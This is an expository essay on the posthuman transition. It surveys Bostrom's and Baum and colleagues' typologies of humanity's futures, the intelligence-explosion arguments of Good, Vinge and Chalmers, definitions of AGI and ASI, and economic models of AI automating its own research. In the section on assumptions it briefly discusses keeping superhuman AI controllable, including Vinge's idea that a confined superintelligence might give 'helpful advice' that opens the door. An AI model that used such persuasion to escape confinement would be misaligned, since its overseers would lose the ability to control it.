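# The posthuman transition: the step from human-level to vastly superhuman intelligence and what it assumes

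## What a posthuman transition is, and what the idea assumes

A posthuman transition is a hypothetical change in human civilisation that would radically alter its basic features, such as how long people live, how many of them there are, and how well they can think. Writers on the long-run future have proposed that people might bring it about by enhancing their own biology, running human minds as software, or building machines far more capable than themselves. Much of the debate concerns machines, particularly the step from artificial intelligence (AI) at roughly human level to AI far above it. In principle, a posthuman condition of life could exist without a superintelligent system, and vice versa.

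### Four families of futures

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) sorted humanity's possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. The scheme follows one variable, the general level of technological capability, and leaves out nearly everything else that ordinary forecasts cover. "Technology" here includes language, institutions and double-entry bookkeeping as well as machines. Bostrom does not call a rise in that level "progress", because more capability need not make anything better.

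A species can end in two ways. Humans might die out with nothing to continue what they began, or they might turn into something that no longer counts as *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom classifies only the first as extinction and the second as posthumanity.

Recurrent collapse is an endless cycle in which a global civilisation falls, recovers and falls again. A single collapse does not count, since the survivors may rebuild and go on to any of the other futures. The cycle needs a cause that brings down every advanced civilisation but never kills everyone. All recorded collapses were local, so a global cycle of this kind has no precedent.

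In a plateau, capability might stay close to where it is now, or it might climb a good deal further but stop short of any fundamental change in human life. Bostrom considers both unlikely to last. In the remaining family, posthumanity, capability rises past the threshold. One family can lead to another, since a cycle of collapses can end in extinction or in a breakthrough, and a posthuman civilisation might later fall back into the human condition.

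### What counts as posthuman

Bostrom calls a condition posthuman if it has at least one of six characteristics:

- a population above one trillion
- a life expectancy above 500 years
- a large share of people whose cognitive capacities lie more than two standard deviations above today's human maximum
- near-complete control by most people, most of the time, over what their senses receive
- psychological suffering becoming rare
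- any other change as large or as profound as one of these

Meeting any one of these criteria is enough. A trillion people with ordinary bodies and minds would meet the first. A medical end to ageing would meet the second even if nobody became more intelligent, because a person who kept the mortality risk of a 20-year-old for life could expect to live about a thousand years, by Bostrom's figure. Unlike some other uses of "posthuman", this one does not require a direct modification of human nature, because it depends on how far the human condition has changed, whatever the cause.

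Whole brain emulation, or uploading, could meet several criteria at once. It means scanning a human brain in detail and running the result as software. Uploaded people could copy themselves, would not age, and could live in virtual surroundings of their choice.

The last item on the list is a catch-all, and Bostrom admits that the whole definition is vague and somewhat arbitrary. The catch-all makes the prediction "humanity will become posthuman" easier to fulfil. It also makes the prediction harder to refute, because a sceptic has to rule out every change of comparable size, including those nobody has thought of yet.

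### A second typology

Ten years later, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) proposed a different division, which only partly matches the earlier one. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, they define a trajectory as the path civilisation takes over the entire period in which it could continue to exist. They distinguish status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation and astronomical trajectories.

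| Future | Bostrom | Baum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | Extinction | Catastrophe |
| Civilisation collapses but some people survive | Recurrent collapse, if the cycle never ends | Catastrophe |
| Life stays broadly as it is | Plateau | Status quo |
| Technology climbs well above today's level and stops short of radical change | Plateau | Status quo, if people today would still recognise the result |
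| Technology changes life radically | Posthumanity | Technological transformation |
| Civilisation spreads beyond Earth | No separate family | Astronomical |

Baum and colleagues' classes of trajectory overlap. A technological breakthrough could lead to a catastrophe or to expansion into space, and they discuss nanotechnology, biotechnology and AI as technologies that could do either. A "transformation" in their sense can therefore be good or bad. They also consider trajectories with negative value, in which powerful technology leaves people worse off than if they had no experience at all.

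Their definition of human civilisation is also very broad. It includes any civilisation that traces back to the present human population, including one led by non-biological beings that humans engineered. By that definition, a world run by machines would continue human civilisation even if few humans remained, though many readers would call that extinction.

One result in the paper bears on whether the speed of a transition matters. It compares a civilisation that grows as 2^t, where t is time, with one that follows the same path n years later, 2^(t−n). If growth continues for ever or stops on a fixed date, the delayed civilisation stays smaller for good. If growth stops at a fixed size, such as a natural carrying capacity, the delayed civilisation catches up and loses nothing in the long run. The long-run loss from a delay therefore depends on what eventually ends the growth, which nobody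 knows.

### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through an obituary. In *John von Neumann*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his late colleague about the accelerating progress of technology. He wrote that this progress appeared to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The one-sentence remark concerns technology in general and does not mention intelligent machines.

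In an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) argued that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He said the outcome might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race.

The better-known statement came six years later in Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often drop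 this condition. Bostrom quotes the passage without it, and so does the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) in *The Singularity*.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its modern form. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise: individual computers, large computer networks and their users, intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human intellect. Any of them would bring on what he called the Post-Human era. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have had normal technical progress in mind, but Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence essential. Without it, he thought, the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

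He also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind running very fast. "Strong superhumanity" is a qualitatively different mind. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind run at high speed, which might never produce one human insight, even after a thousand years' worth of dog thoughts.

Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, but none was. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 has not yet passed.

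"Singularity" has since acquired several meanings, which Chalmers sorts by strictness. Loosely, it refers to any technological change so rapid that its consequences become unpredictable. Very strictly, it means a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers himself uses it for an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, whether or not it reaches infinity. Bostrom uses "singularity hypothesis" for the claim that the transition to a posthuman condition will be extremely abrupt. He cautions that people who expect an abrupt change usually also expect it within a few decades, but that these are separate claims, since a sudden transition could be a thousand years away and a slow one could already have begun.

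### Human-level and superhuman AI

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), gives the most concrete recent definitions. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system roughly as intelligent as a single human, meaning that it matches median human performance on most cognitive tasks. Current AI models already exceed people in many respects but lack generality, so the first AGI would be superhuman at many tasks.

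Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain.

Any definition relative to human performance sets a bar that keeps rising, because better tools make people more capable. In the extreme case, a group of humans could match any ASI by building one and giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues deal with this by fixing the tools. Their ASI reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology and cultural artefacts of 2010. It also works at least roughly ten times faster, so it does hundreds of thousands of person-years of expert work in about one year. The group of experts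 is about the size of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. A single ASI may also consist of millions of instances running in parallel.

They considered and rejected a stricter "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system would count as ASI only if adding a large group of humans to it made practically no difference to its performance. They objected partly because the phrase is misleading. Even if people could add no useful thinking, it would still take people to get what people find worthwhile out of the system.

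Other writers set the bar elsewhere. Good's machine has to surpass any individual, which is a lower bar than surpassing a research field. Chalmers writes "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Nobody can measure the mouse comparison, but one can at least imagine how to test a machine against ten years' output of a research field. A system that performs at expert level in every domain, but no higher, would sit between AGI and ASI. Anyone assessing a claim that superintelligence is near first needs to know which of these bars the speaker means.

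### Six assumptions

The idea of a posthuman transition through superhuman AI rests on six assumptions. Few of its advocates state them all.

1. Cognitive ability falls on something like one scale, and human level is a point on it. Chalmers concedes that his argument depends on this, because "more intelligent than any human" means nothing if the two cannot be compared. Genewein and colleagues also posit a continuum, although they allow that real systems may have jagged profiles, well above people at one task and below them at another.

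2. There is much reachable room above that point. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human brains come close to the physical limits of processing. Limits exist all the same, and Genewein and colleagues list several that would bind any ASI, among them the speed of light and the time that experiments on living organisms take.

3. Some route leads there. Genewein and colleagues discuss four: scaling up present methods, new kinds of algorithm, large collectives of AI systems, and AI that improves AI. One would be enough. Vinge sketched what failure on every route might look like, with very powerful hardware, a golden age of gadgets, and machines that never "wake up".

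4. The passage is short by historical standards. Writers differ enormously on what "short" means. Vinge pictured the Post-Human era a month or two after the decisive event, or possibly a day or two. Chalmers, who wanted a conservative version, allowed decades for each step above human level.

5. Greater intelligence changes human life, and not only test scores. Bostrom points out that obtaining a capability does not mean that people will use it in any particular way, or at all. An ASI could beat every expert on paper while life expectancy, population and suffering stayed roughly where they were.

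6. People can steer both the process and its products. Good's proviso about docility concerns the product. Vinge doubted that confinement would work: a prisoner whose jailers thought a million times more slowly would sooner or later give them "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. He was no more hopeful about the process, because he thought the competitive advantage of automation so strong that a ban would merely ensure that somebody else got there first.

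Different claims about the future depend on different assumptions in this list. The bare claim that a posthuman condition will eventually come assumes that there is a route to some radical change and that new capabilities will reach people's lives (assumption 5). It doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, since very long lives or a population of a trillion would also count as posthuman, and it allows for a transition that lasts ten centuries.

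To be a discrete event that a later historian could date, the transition must also be short (assumption 4). Slow growth to the same point would satisfy Bostrom's criteria without any recognisable step. If the supposed step is from human-level to vastly superhuman machines, the argument also needs the common scale, the room above human level and the route through AI (assumptions 1 to 3).

The transition is worth aiming at only if people can direct, correct or stop what they have set going (assumption 6), and this could fail even if the other five assumptions held. Good saw the problem when he tried to estimate the value of his machine. He took a published estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain", meaning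 that its value could be negative.

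## The case that a posthuman condition comes sooner or later

The most modest claim about the posthuman transition is that it will happen eventually, whether quickly or slowly, unless something destroys civilisation first. Bostrom defends this claim in *The Future of Humanity*, mainly by looking for something that could keep humanity in its present condition permanently and finding no convincing candidate.

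His claim does not depend on AI or any other single technology. He also lists biotechnology and nanotechnology as possible routes. He asks people who doubt that such technologies will arrive whether they mean never or only not soon: "Not even in 50 years? 200 years? 10,000 years?"

Bostrom starts from what he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture, which states that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compares research effort to sand poured into a large box. Where the sand is poured determines which piles rise first, but if the pouring continues, the box fills up. He accepts that the conjecture could be false, since a capability might be physically possible yet unattainable with any amount of effort.

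### Three explanations for a permanent plateau

Bostrom considers a permanent plateau at today's level of development implausible, because it would mean that humanity happened to reach its final condition during a period of exceptionally rapid change. If the world economy kept growing as it had in the half century before he wrote, it would be seven times larger by 2050 and almost 50 times larger by 2100. A later plateau avoids this coincidence, but something would still have to stop development before life changes radically, and Bostrom considers three explanations of what that could be.

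Bostrom thinks the laws of physics appear to permit several forms of posthuman condition, and he sees no fundamental obstacle to the technologies required. Physical impossibility is the weakest of the three explanations for why a posthuman condition might never arrive, because physics would have to rule out everything that counts as posthuman, including very long lives for people with ordinary minds.

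A posthuman condition might instead be possible but too difficult to reach. A long series of hard steps would only delay it if each step is feasible. Difficulty would prevent it forever only if the work could not be divided into feasible steps. Every route would have to pass through enormously complex systems that tolerate no errors and that nobody could build by trial and error or assemble from separately tested parts.

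Bostrom mentions several arguments for complexity barriers of this kind. In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that safety mechanisms often backfire because the complexity they add creates new ways for things to go wrong. For example, adding guards at a secure site increases the chance that attackers can recruit one. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that software development had run into a complexity barrier. Others have made a similar informal argument against molecular manufacturing, which would build objects with atomic precision.

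Bostrom calls all these arguments problematic but does not explain why. His main reply is that a defender of the plateau has to show that barriers block every relevant technology. A barrier in software, for example, would not stop biologists from slowing ageing. The limit might also lie in society. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter attributed past collapses to falling returns on bureaucracies, colonies and other kinds of social complexity. But for a plateau, falling returns would have to produce stagnation instead of collapse, and it is unclear that posthuman technologies require a more complex society than today's.

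Bostrom's reply about feasible steps assumes that people will keep trying and will have the resources to continue. If each step requires far more resources than the last, and the supply does not keep pace, a civilisation might never finish the series, even though no single step is impossible.

Finally, humanity might "decide" to stop. Bostrom puts the word in quotation marks because institutions or attitudes could block development without anyone intending it. He sets four challenges for this explanation:

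1. Enough unwillingness must arise to overcome what looks like an inexorable process of innovation.
2. The halt must cover every country and every underground movement.
3. Nobody must overturn it, even over tens of thousands of years.
4. Whatever causes the halt must not itself create a posthuman condition, as global mind control or intensive surveillance might.

Permanence is especially hard to achieve. For an agreement to have even odds of lasting 10,000 years, its chance of failing must average no more than about 0.7% per century, or about 0.07% for 100,000 years. No treaty or state has lasted anywhere near that long. A halt could survive some lapses, though. A ban that broke down for ten years and then returned might still prevent a technology that takes 50 years to develop.

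### Why the status quo may not last

Baum and colleagues argue that civilisation is unlikely to remain broadly recognisable to people today. The Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years, and major extinction events have been frequent enough in Earth's history that civilisation is unlikely to survive in its present form even that long. They also point out that agriculture and industry have already changed civilisation's course, and they take the current pace of change as a sign that another major transformation is likely relatively soon.

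They admit that they may underestimate how long the status quo could last, since civilisation might be highly resilient and radical breakthroughs might be hard to achieve. But they argue that people living in a civilisation are at least as likely to overestimate how durable it is.

Their conclusion is weaker than Bostrom's. They expect civilisation either to die out or to transform. The evidence from astronomy and past extinctions doesn't favour transformation, and only the short record of agriculture, industry and recent technology does.

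### How the odds change with time

Bostrom argues that the longer the period, the less likely civilisation is to stay within the human condition throughout. He says that a cycle of recurrent collapse will end with probability one unless the chance of breaking out of it falls to zero quickly enough. The same mathematics applies to a plateau.

If each of a large number of civilisations has a 1% chance per century of leaving the human condition, either by becoming posthuman or by dying out, about 37% (0.99^100) will still be in it after 10,000 years, and about 0.004% (0.99^1000) after 100,000 years. Half will have left after about 6,900 years, so a departure that is practically certain in the long run may still take longer than all of recorded history.

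The result changes if the chance falls fast. Suppose the chance in century n is 1% divided by n², which makes it 1% in the first century, 0.25% in the second and 0.01% in the tenth. The chances over all centuries add up to only about 1.6%, so about 98% of civilisations remain in the human condition for ever.

The share of civilisations that remain in their current condition shrinks to zero if the chances of leaving it in each future century add up to infinity. If the chances add up to a finite number, and leaving is not certain in any single century, some civilisations never leave. A chance of 1% divided by n in the nth century gives an infinite sum, but a chance that fell slightly faster could give a finite one.

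| Chance of leaving in century n | Remaining after 10,000 years | After 100,000 years | After a billion years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically none | none |
| 1% / n | 95% | 93% | 85% | none |
| 1% / n² | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

If a civilisation's chance of leaving the human condition in the nth century is 1%/n, Bostrom's proviso is satisfied, but 85% of civilisations would still be in that condition after a billion years, by which time Earth may be uninhabitable. Departure reaches probability one only over infinite time. For it to be likely within any period that matters, the chance per century has to stay roughly level or fall slowly.

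Nobody has measured the chance per century that humanity reaches a posthuman condition. It could rise, since knowledge accumulates and each generation starts closer to the threshold, or fall, if societies became steadily better at preventing change. This uncertainty limits how confident anyone can be that the transition eventually happens. Someone who gives a 10% probability to the chance falling quickly, and 90% to it staying at 1% per century, should also give almost 10% to humanity never leaving its present condition.

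### Extinction and failed recovery

The calculation counts extinction as a departure. If the 1% consists of a 0.8% chance of extinction and a 0.2% chance of becoming posthuman, four out of five civilisations that leave will die out, and the probability of ever becoming posthuman levels off at 20%. Bostrom is right that the cumulative probability of posthumanity increases with time, but so does the cumulative probability of extinction, and a civilisation that has died out can't become posthuman.

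Some of the extinction estimates Bostrom cites are high. The philosopher John Leslie estimated a 30% chance that humanity will not survive the next five centuries, or about 7% per century if the risk is constant. At that rate, a posthuman transition would be more likely than extinction only if its chance exceeded 7% per century. Leslie based his figure partly on the controversial "Doomsday argument", which infers how long humanity will last from where people alive today fall in the order of all human births. Bostrom also warns of publication bias, because scholars who consider the risks severe may be more likely to write books about them.

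The risk of extinction may not stay constant. Bostrom suggests that the next few centuries could be a critical phase, after which settlements in space or superintelligent planning would make civilisation much safer. If so, the outcome depends much more on that phase than on the very long run.

Civilisation could also collapse and never recover, without everyone dying. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that would leave survivors but permanently prevent them from rebuilding. Baum and colleagues are less confident. Industry developed only once, in Britain, and may have depended on an unusual combination of expensive labour, cheap energy and cheap capital. Earlier generations would already have burned the most accessible fossil fuels and mined the best ores, but survivors would still have hydropower and a great deal of processed metal in the ruins of cities. If a catastrophe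 did destroy industry, Baum and colleagues tentatively consider recovery and permanent loss about equally likely.

A world that remained agricultural until it died out would never become posthuman, and none of Bostrom's three explanations for a plateau covers it. He would classify it as an existential disaster, meaning one that destroys intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limits its potential, but this classification doesn't make it less likely.

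### How much the definition helps

The prediction is considerably safer because meeting any one of Bostrom's six criteria is enough. Even without the catch-all, if the other five were independent and each had only a 20% chance of ever being met, the chance of at least one being met would be about 67%. They are not independent, since a permanent collapse or a worldwide halt would prevent all five. Even so, some posthuman condition is much more likely than any particular one.

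The population criterion shows how ambiguous the threshold is. When Bostrom wrote, there were about 6.6 billion people, so a trillion would be about 150 times as many. Ten thousand years earlier there were about 5 million, so the population had already grown more than 1,300-fold. This growth supports his view that enormous changes happen, but it also means that people today might already count as posthuman by a hunter-gatherer's standards.

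Current trends do not lead to a trillion people, however. The United Nations projections that Baum and colleagues cite range from roughly 9.5 to 13.5 billion people in 2100, with growth slowing. Bostrom gives the world average life expectancy as 67 years and estimates that it has perhaps tripled since the Pleistocene. Reaching 500 years would require a further increase of more than sevenfold. If "posthuman" means very long lives or minds beyond today's human range, past growth is weaker evidence for the prediction, which then depends more on the Technological Completion Conjecture.

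### Whether a regime or a ban could last

Bostrom concedes that a plateau could last longer than a cycle of collapses, because a very stable political system could use greatly increased powers of surveillance and population control to preserve itself. This fits poorly with his earlier suggestion that global surveillance might amount to a posthuman condition. A police state whose citizens had ordinary lifespans and minds need not meet any of the five specific criteria, so only the catch-all criterion could make it posthuman.

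If the catch-all does not apply, such a regime is a counterexample to the claim that humanity must eventually leave its present condition. The chance of leaving could also fall quickly under such a regime, because it might improve its means of control with each century in power. Bostrom can reply that no regime has ever lasted on this scale, but no past regime had the technology he describes.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) calls a general renunciation of technology "exceedingly unpromising", because inventive activity would have to cease almost everywhere. He also considers it so harmful that it would count as an existential catastrophe. He does support narrower restraint, such as discouraging research into lasers that could make it easier to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. More broadly, he wants dangerous technologies to advance more slowly than protective ones.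 This can be worthwhile even if people eventually develop every possible technology, because the order in which the technologies arrive still matters.

Bostrom's statements about AI are less consistent. In the Oxford Martin School's undated *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, he calls the question of whether to stop building AI "somewhat idle", because many fields contribute to it and he saw no prospect of stopping. In a November 2023 interview with Florence Read of the online magazine UnHerd, he still thought it unlikely that the world would end up in a "permafrost" in which nobody ever develops advanced AI, but less unlikely than he had a year before.

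He had stigma in mind as the cause. If it became impossible to say anything positive about AI, a more or less permanent ban might follow. This is one possible answer to his own question of how enough unwillingness could arise. He also told Read that AI might let a powerful regime work out what each citizen thinks and intends, and perhaps make itself "immune to overthrow", which would help make a ban permanent.

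Banning AI would not be enough to produce a plateau, because biological routes would remain open. Bostrom also did not expect civilisation to wait safely, since he thought it unlikely to stay on track for a thousand years.

### Whether a posthuman condition could be reversed

"Sooner or later" means only that civilisation will reach a posthuman condition at some point, not that it will stay there, since a posthuman civilisation might fall back. If civilisations had a 1% chance per century of becoming posthuman and a 1% chance per century of falling back, and none died out, about half would be posthuman at any time in the distant future. If the chance of falling back were 0.1%, about 91% would be.

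Bostrom suggests one might argue that the chance of a posthuman condition being reversed would decline over time, for much the same reasons that extinction might become less likely. A civilisation spread over many solar systems would be harder to reverse than one on a single planet. Baum and colleagues include a trajectory in which civilisation grows exponentially and then crashes. If that civilisation had been posthuman for 200 years before the crash, Bostrom's prediction would still have come true.

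### What the argument leaves open about timing

Bostrom's later books and papers do not turn the argument into a forecast. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he asks what would give life meaning if people had developed superintelligence safely and governed it well, so that nobody needed human labour any more. Hammerton (2024) explains, in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, that Bostrom assumes this success. The Independent described this future as possibly "years or millennia away".

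In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) judges when to develop superintelligence by the interests of people alive now. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In *Import AI 445*, Clark (2026) quotes him as saying that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

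The earlier argument does not support this urgency. A delay of 1,000 years makes little difference to whether humanity ever becomes posthuman, provided that it survives the wait, but it could prevent anyone alive today from benefiting. The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström, one of Baum's co-authors, has also argued that the status quo is unlikely to last. But in *full speed ahead*, he describes Bostrom's 2026 position as accelerationism and finds it "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

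## The case that the step beyond human level is abrupt

The prediction that a posthuman condition will arrive sooner or later would hold even if it took a thousand years. People who expect an abrupt step rely on an additional mechanism, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. I. J. Good described this loop in a few sentences. Later writers broke the argument into premises, wrote equations for the loop, and tried to estimate whether it would accelerate or die away.

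### Good's loop and Chalmers's premises

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that Good's intelligence explosion requires a repetition that Good left implicit, in which each new system is better at designing AI than the system that designed it. This is now called recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term broadly, to include cases where people at a company still do nearly all the research and cases where the gains soon taper off.

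A loop of this kind will not necessarily keep accelerating. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a system can improve at most tasks without improving at those that hold back AI research, and more research does not always lead to better systems.

Chalmers made the repetition explicit in 2010. His argument has three premises, each of which holds only "absent defeaters":

1. Before long, there will be AI of at least human-level intelligence.
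2. If there is such AI, there will soon afterwards be AI+, which surpasses every human.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon afterwards be the vastly superhuman AI++.

If all three hold, AI++ will eventually exist unless something prevents it. "Before long" can mean within centuries, and "soon afterwards" within decades.

Chalmers gives two reasons for the first premise. The brain is a machine that people could in principle emulate, and evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it too. The next premise requires an "extendible" method, which people can improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible. Brain emulation is not extendible on its own either, because a more accurate emulation is only a more faithful copy.

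The third premise, Good's loop, rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, capability rises 117-fold in 50 generations. But if each gain is only half the previous one (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the total gain levels off at about 21%.

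Chalmers thought that doubting proportionality was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. In his reply to 26 commentaries, he said he was mildly disappointed that none had focused on it. The philosopher David Thorstad has since focused on it in his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, as the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper explains.

A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war, a general loss of interest in more capable machines, and an effective worldwide ban would qualify. He allows that a shortage of resources might count as a defeater, or might mean that the capacity never existed. The exception for defeaters makes his premises easier to accept, but a forecast based on them requires an estimate of how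 likely defeaters are.

The argument supports a large rise in intelligence better than it supports a fast one. Proportionality is about how much each generation gains, not how long a generation lasts. Fifty generations would take just over four years if each lasted a month, and 500 years if each lasted a decade.

### Bostrom's rate equation

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom addressed speed directly with an equation:

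rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled design effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. Until AI reaches roughly human level, people supply most of the effort. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point after which the system itself supplies most of it. Beyond that point, the effort going into improving the system also grows as the system becomes more intelligent.

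If effort is proportional to intelligence, the growth of intelligence depends on how recalcitrance changes. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the two effects cancel out and growth is linear. If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square of intelligence, and the equation gives infinite intelligence at a finite date.

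Effort might also jump suddenly. Bostrom described a "hardware overhang", in which the necessary software arrives after there is already enough computing power to run huge numbers of copies of it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, offers some support for this. The computers that trained a leading AI model in 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards, and Eth and Davidson expected the number to reach many millions within a few years.

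Bostrom was uncertain about the speed of the transition but considered days or weeks plausible. His equation cannot be used to predict the speed, because recalcitrance has no independent measure and can only be inferred by comparing past effort with past progress, as economists do for research in general.

### What the exponent means

Models of recursive self-improvement often start from one equation:

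dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is a measure of AI capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a constant. The exponent r determines how strongly existing capability affects further improvement.

The time A takes to double is proportional to A^(1−r), so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

| r | Growth | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to infinity if the first doubling takes a year |
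|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | Twice as long | Never |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 41% longer | Never |
| 1 | Exponential | The same | Never |
| 1.1 | Hyperbolic | 7% shorter | 15 years |
| 1.5 | Hyperbolic | 29% shorter | 3.4 years |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | Half as long | 2 years |

When r is below 1, growth continues but each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is exactly 1, doublings come at regular intervals. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many fit into a finite period, the end of which mathematicians call a singularity. The date of the singularity depends heavily on how far r exceeds 1. With an r of 1.1, the explosion takes longer than many technological revolutions that are not usually called explosive.

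Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects real capability to become infinite. A hyperbola can still describe much of the rise before growth departs from that curve, much as an exponential describes the early growth of a population that later runs out of food.

### When AI supplies the research labour

To find out what r might be, several economists start from a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995:

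dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In Jones's model, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The other two symbols represent two familiar problems:

- λ (lambda) measures duplicated effort, or "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers working at the same time produce only about 52% more progress.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, or "fishing out". If β is 0.25, each doubling of A reduces the percentage growth rate by about 16%, as long as the number of researchers stays the same.

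With a fixed number of human researchers, r equals 1 − β. This is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, as they have in many fields, so growth is slower than exponential. Exponential growth then requires a growing research workforce.

AI could provide one. Suppose that AI does all the research, and let A now stand for the efficiency of its software. The amount of labour is then the available computing power, C, multiplied by A:

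L = CA

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, this equation has the same form as the earlier one, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is therefore explosive only if λ is greater than β. Doubling A doubles the workforce, which multiplies progress by 2^λ, but also makes the next percentage gain harder by a factor of 2^β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.25, r is 1.35 and each doubling takes about 22% less time than the last.

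Ord notes that this really models a labour explosion, because A measures how efficiently AI of a given level runs, not how intelligent it is. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on increasing intelligence.

The result also assumes that research needs only labour. AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, and with fixed hardware this does not grow with the workforce. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, adds a parameter α (alpha) for the share of software progress that depends on thinking rather than experiments. Growth then accelerates only if λα is greater than β. Their median values are 0.6 for λ, 0.25 for β and 0.5 for α, so the exponent drops from 1.35 to 1.05, and each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last.

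### Estimates of the returns to software research

Eth and Davidson consider what would happen if AI could do all AI research while hardware stayed fixed. In their example, an AI writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two copies of the AI.

If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, progress slows because the work needed grows faster than the workforce. The doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months. If the next doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued forever, there would be infinitely many doublings within eight months. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

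Eth and Davidson also use the letter r, but they define it as the number of times software doubles when the total research done on it doubles. An r of 1 is again the threshold for acceleration, but at other values r differs from the exponent in the growth equation. In their simple model, where copies of the AI do not duplicate each other's work, an r of 2 corresponds to an exponent of 1.5.

Eth and Davidson's best data are estimates by the research group Epoch AI for image recognition between 2012 and 2022, with a median of 1.4 and a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of training data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Eth and Davidson raised the figure for AI to roughly 1 to 4, because training efficiency doesn't measure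 new capabilities or improvements made after the main training run. But past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments, so Eth and Davidson then lowered the figure to about 0.5 to 2, a range that includes both a fizzle and an explosion.

Davidson and Houlden defined r as λα/β, which is meant to answer the same question about software doublings. They began with Epoch's 1.4 and made a series of adjustments:

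| Adjustment | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Training efficiency also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run | 4 |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
| No new, larger scale of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

Their final range is 0.4 to 3.6, which puts the probability of acceleration at about 60%. Only the starting figure comes directly from the history of image recognition, and most of the adjustments rely heavily on judgement. If the last estimate is more than 20% too high, the true value is below 1 and progress decelerates. Even an estimate that is correct for the past might not hold during an explosion, because AI labour would then grow much faster than the other inputs to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists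 measuring the returns to research outside steady growth as work still to be done.

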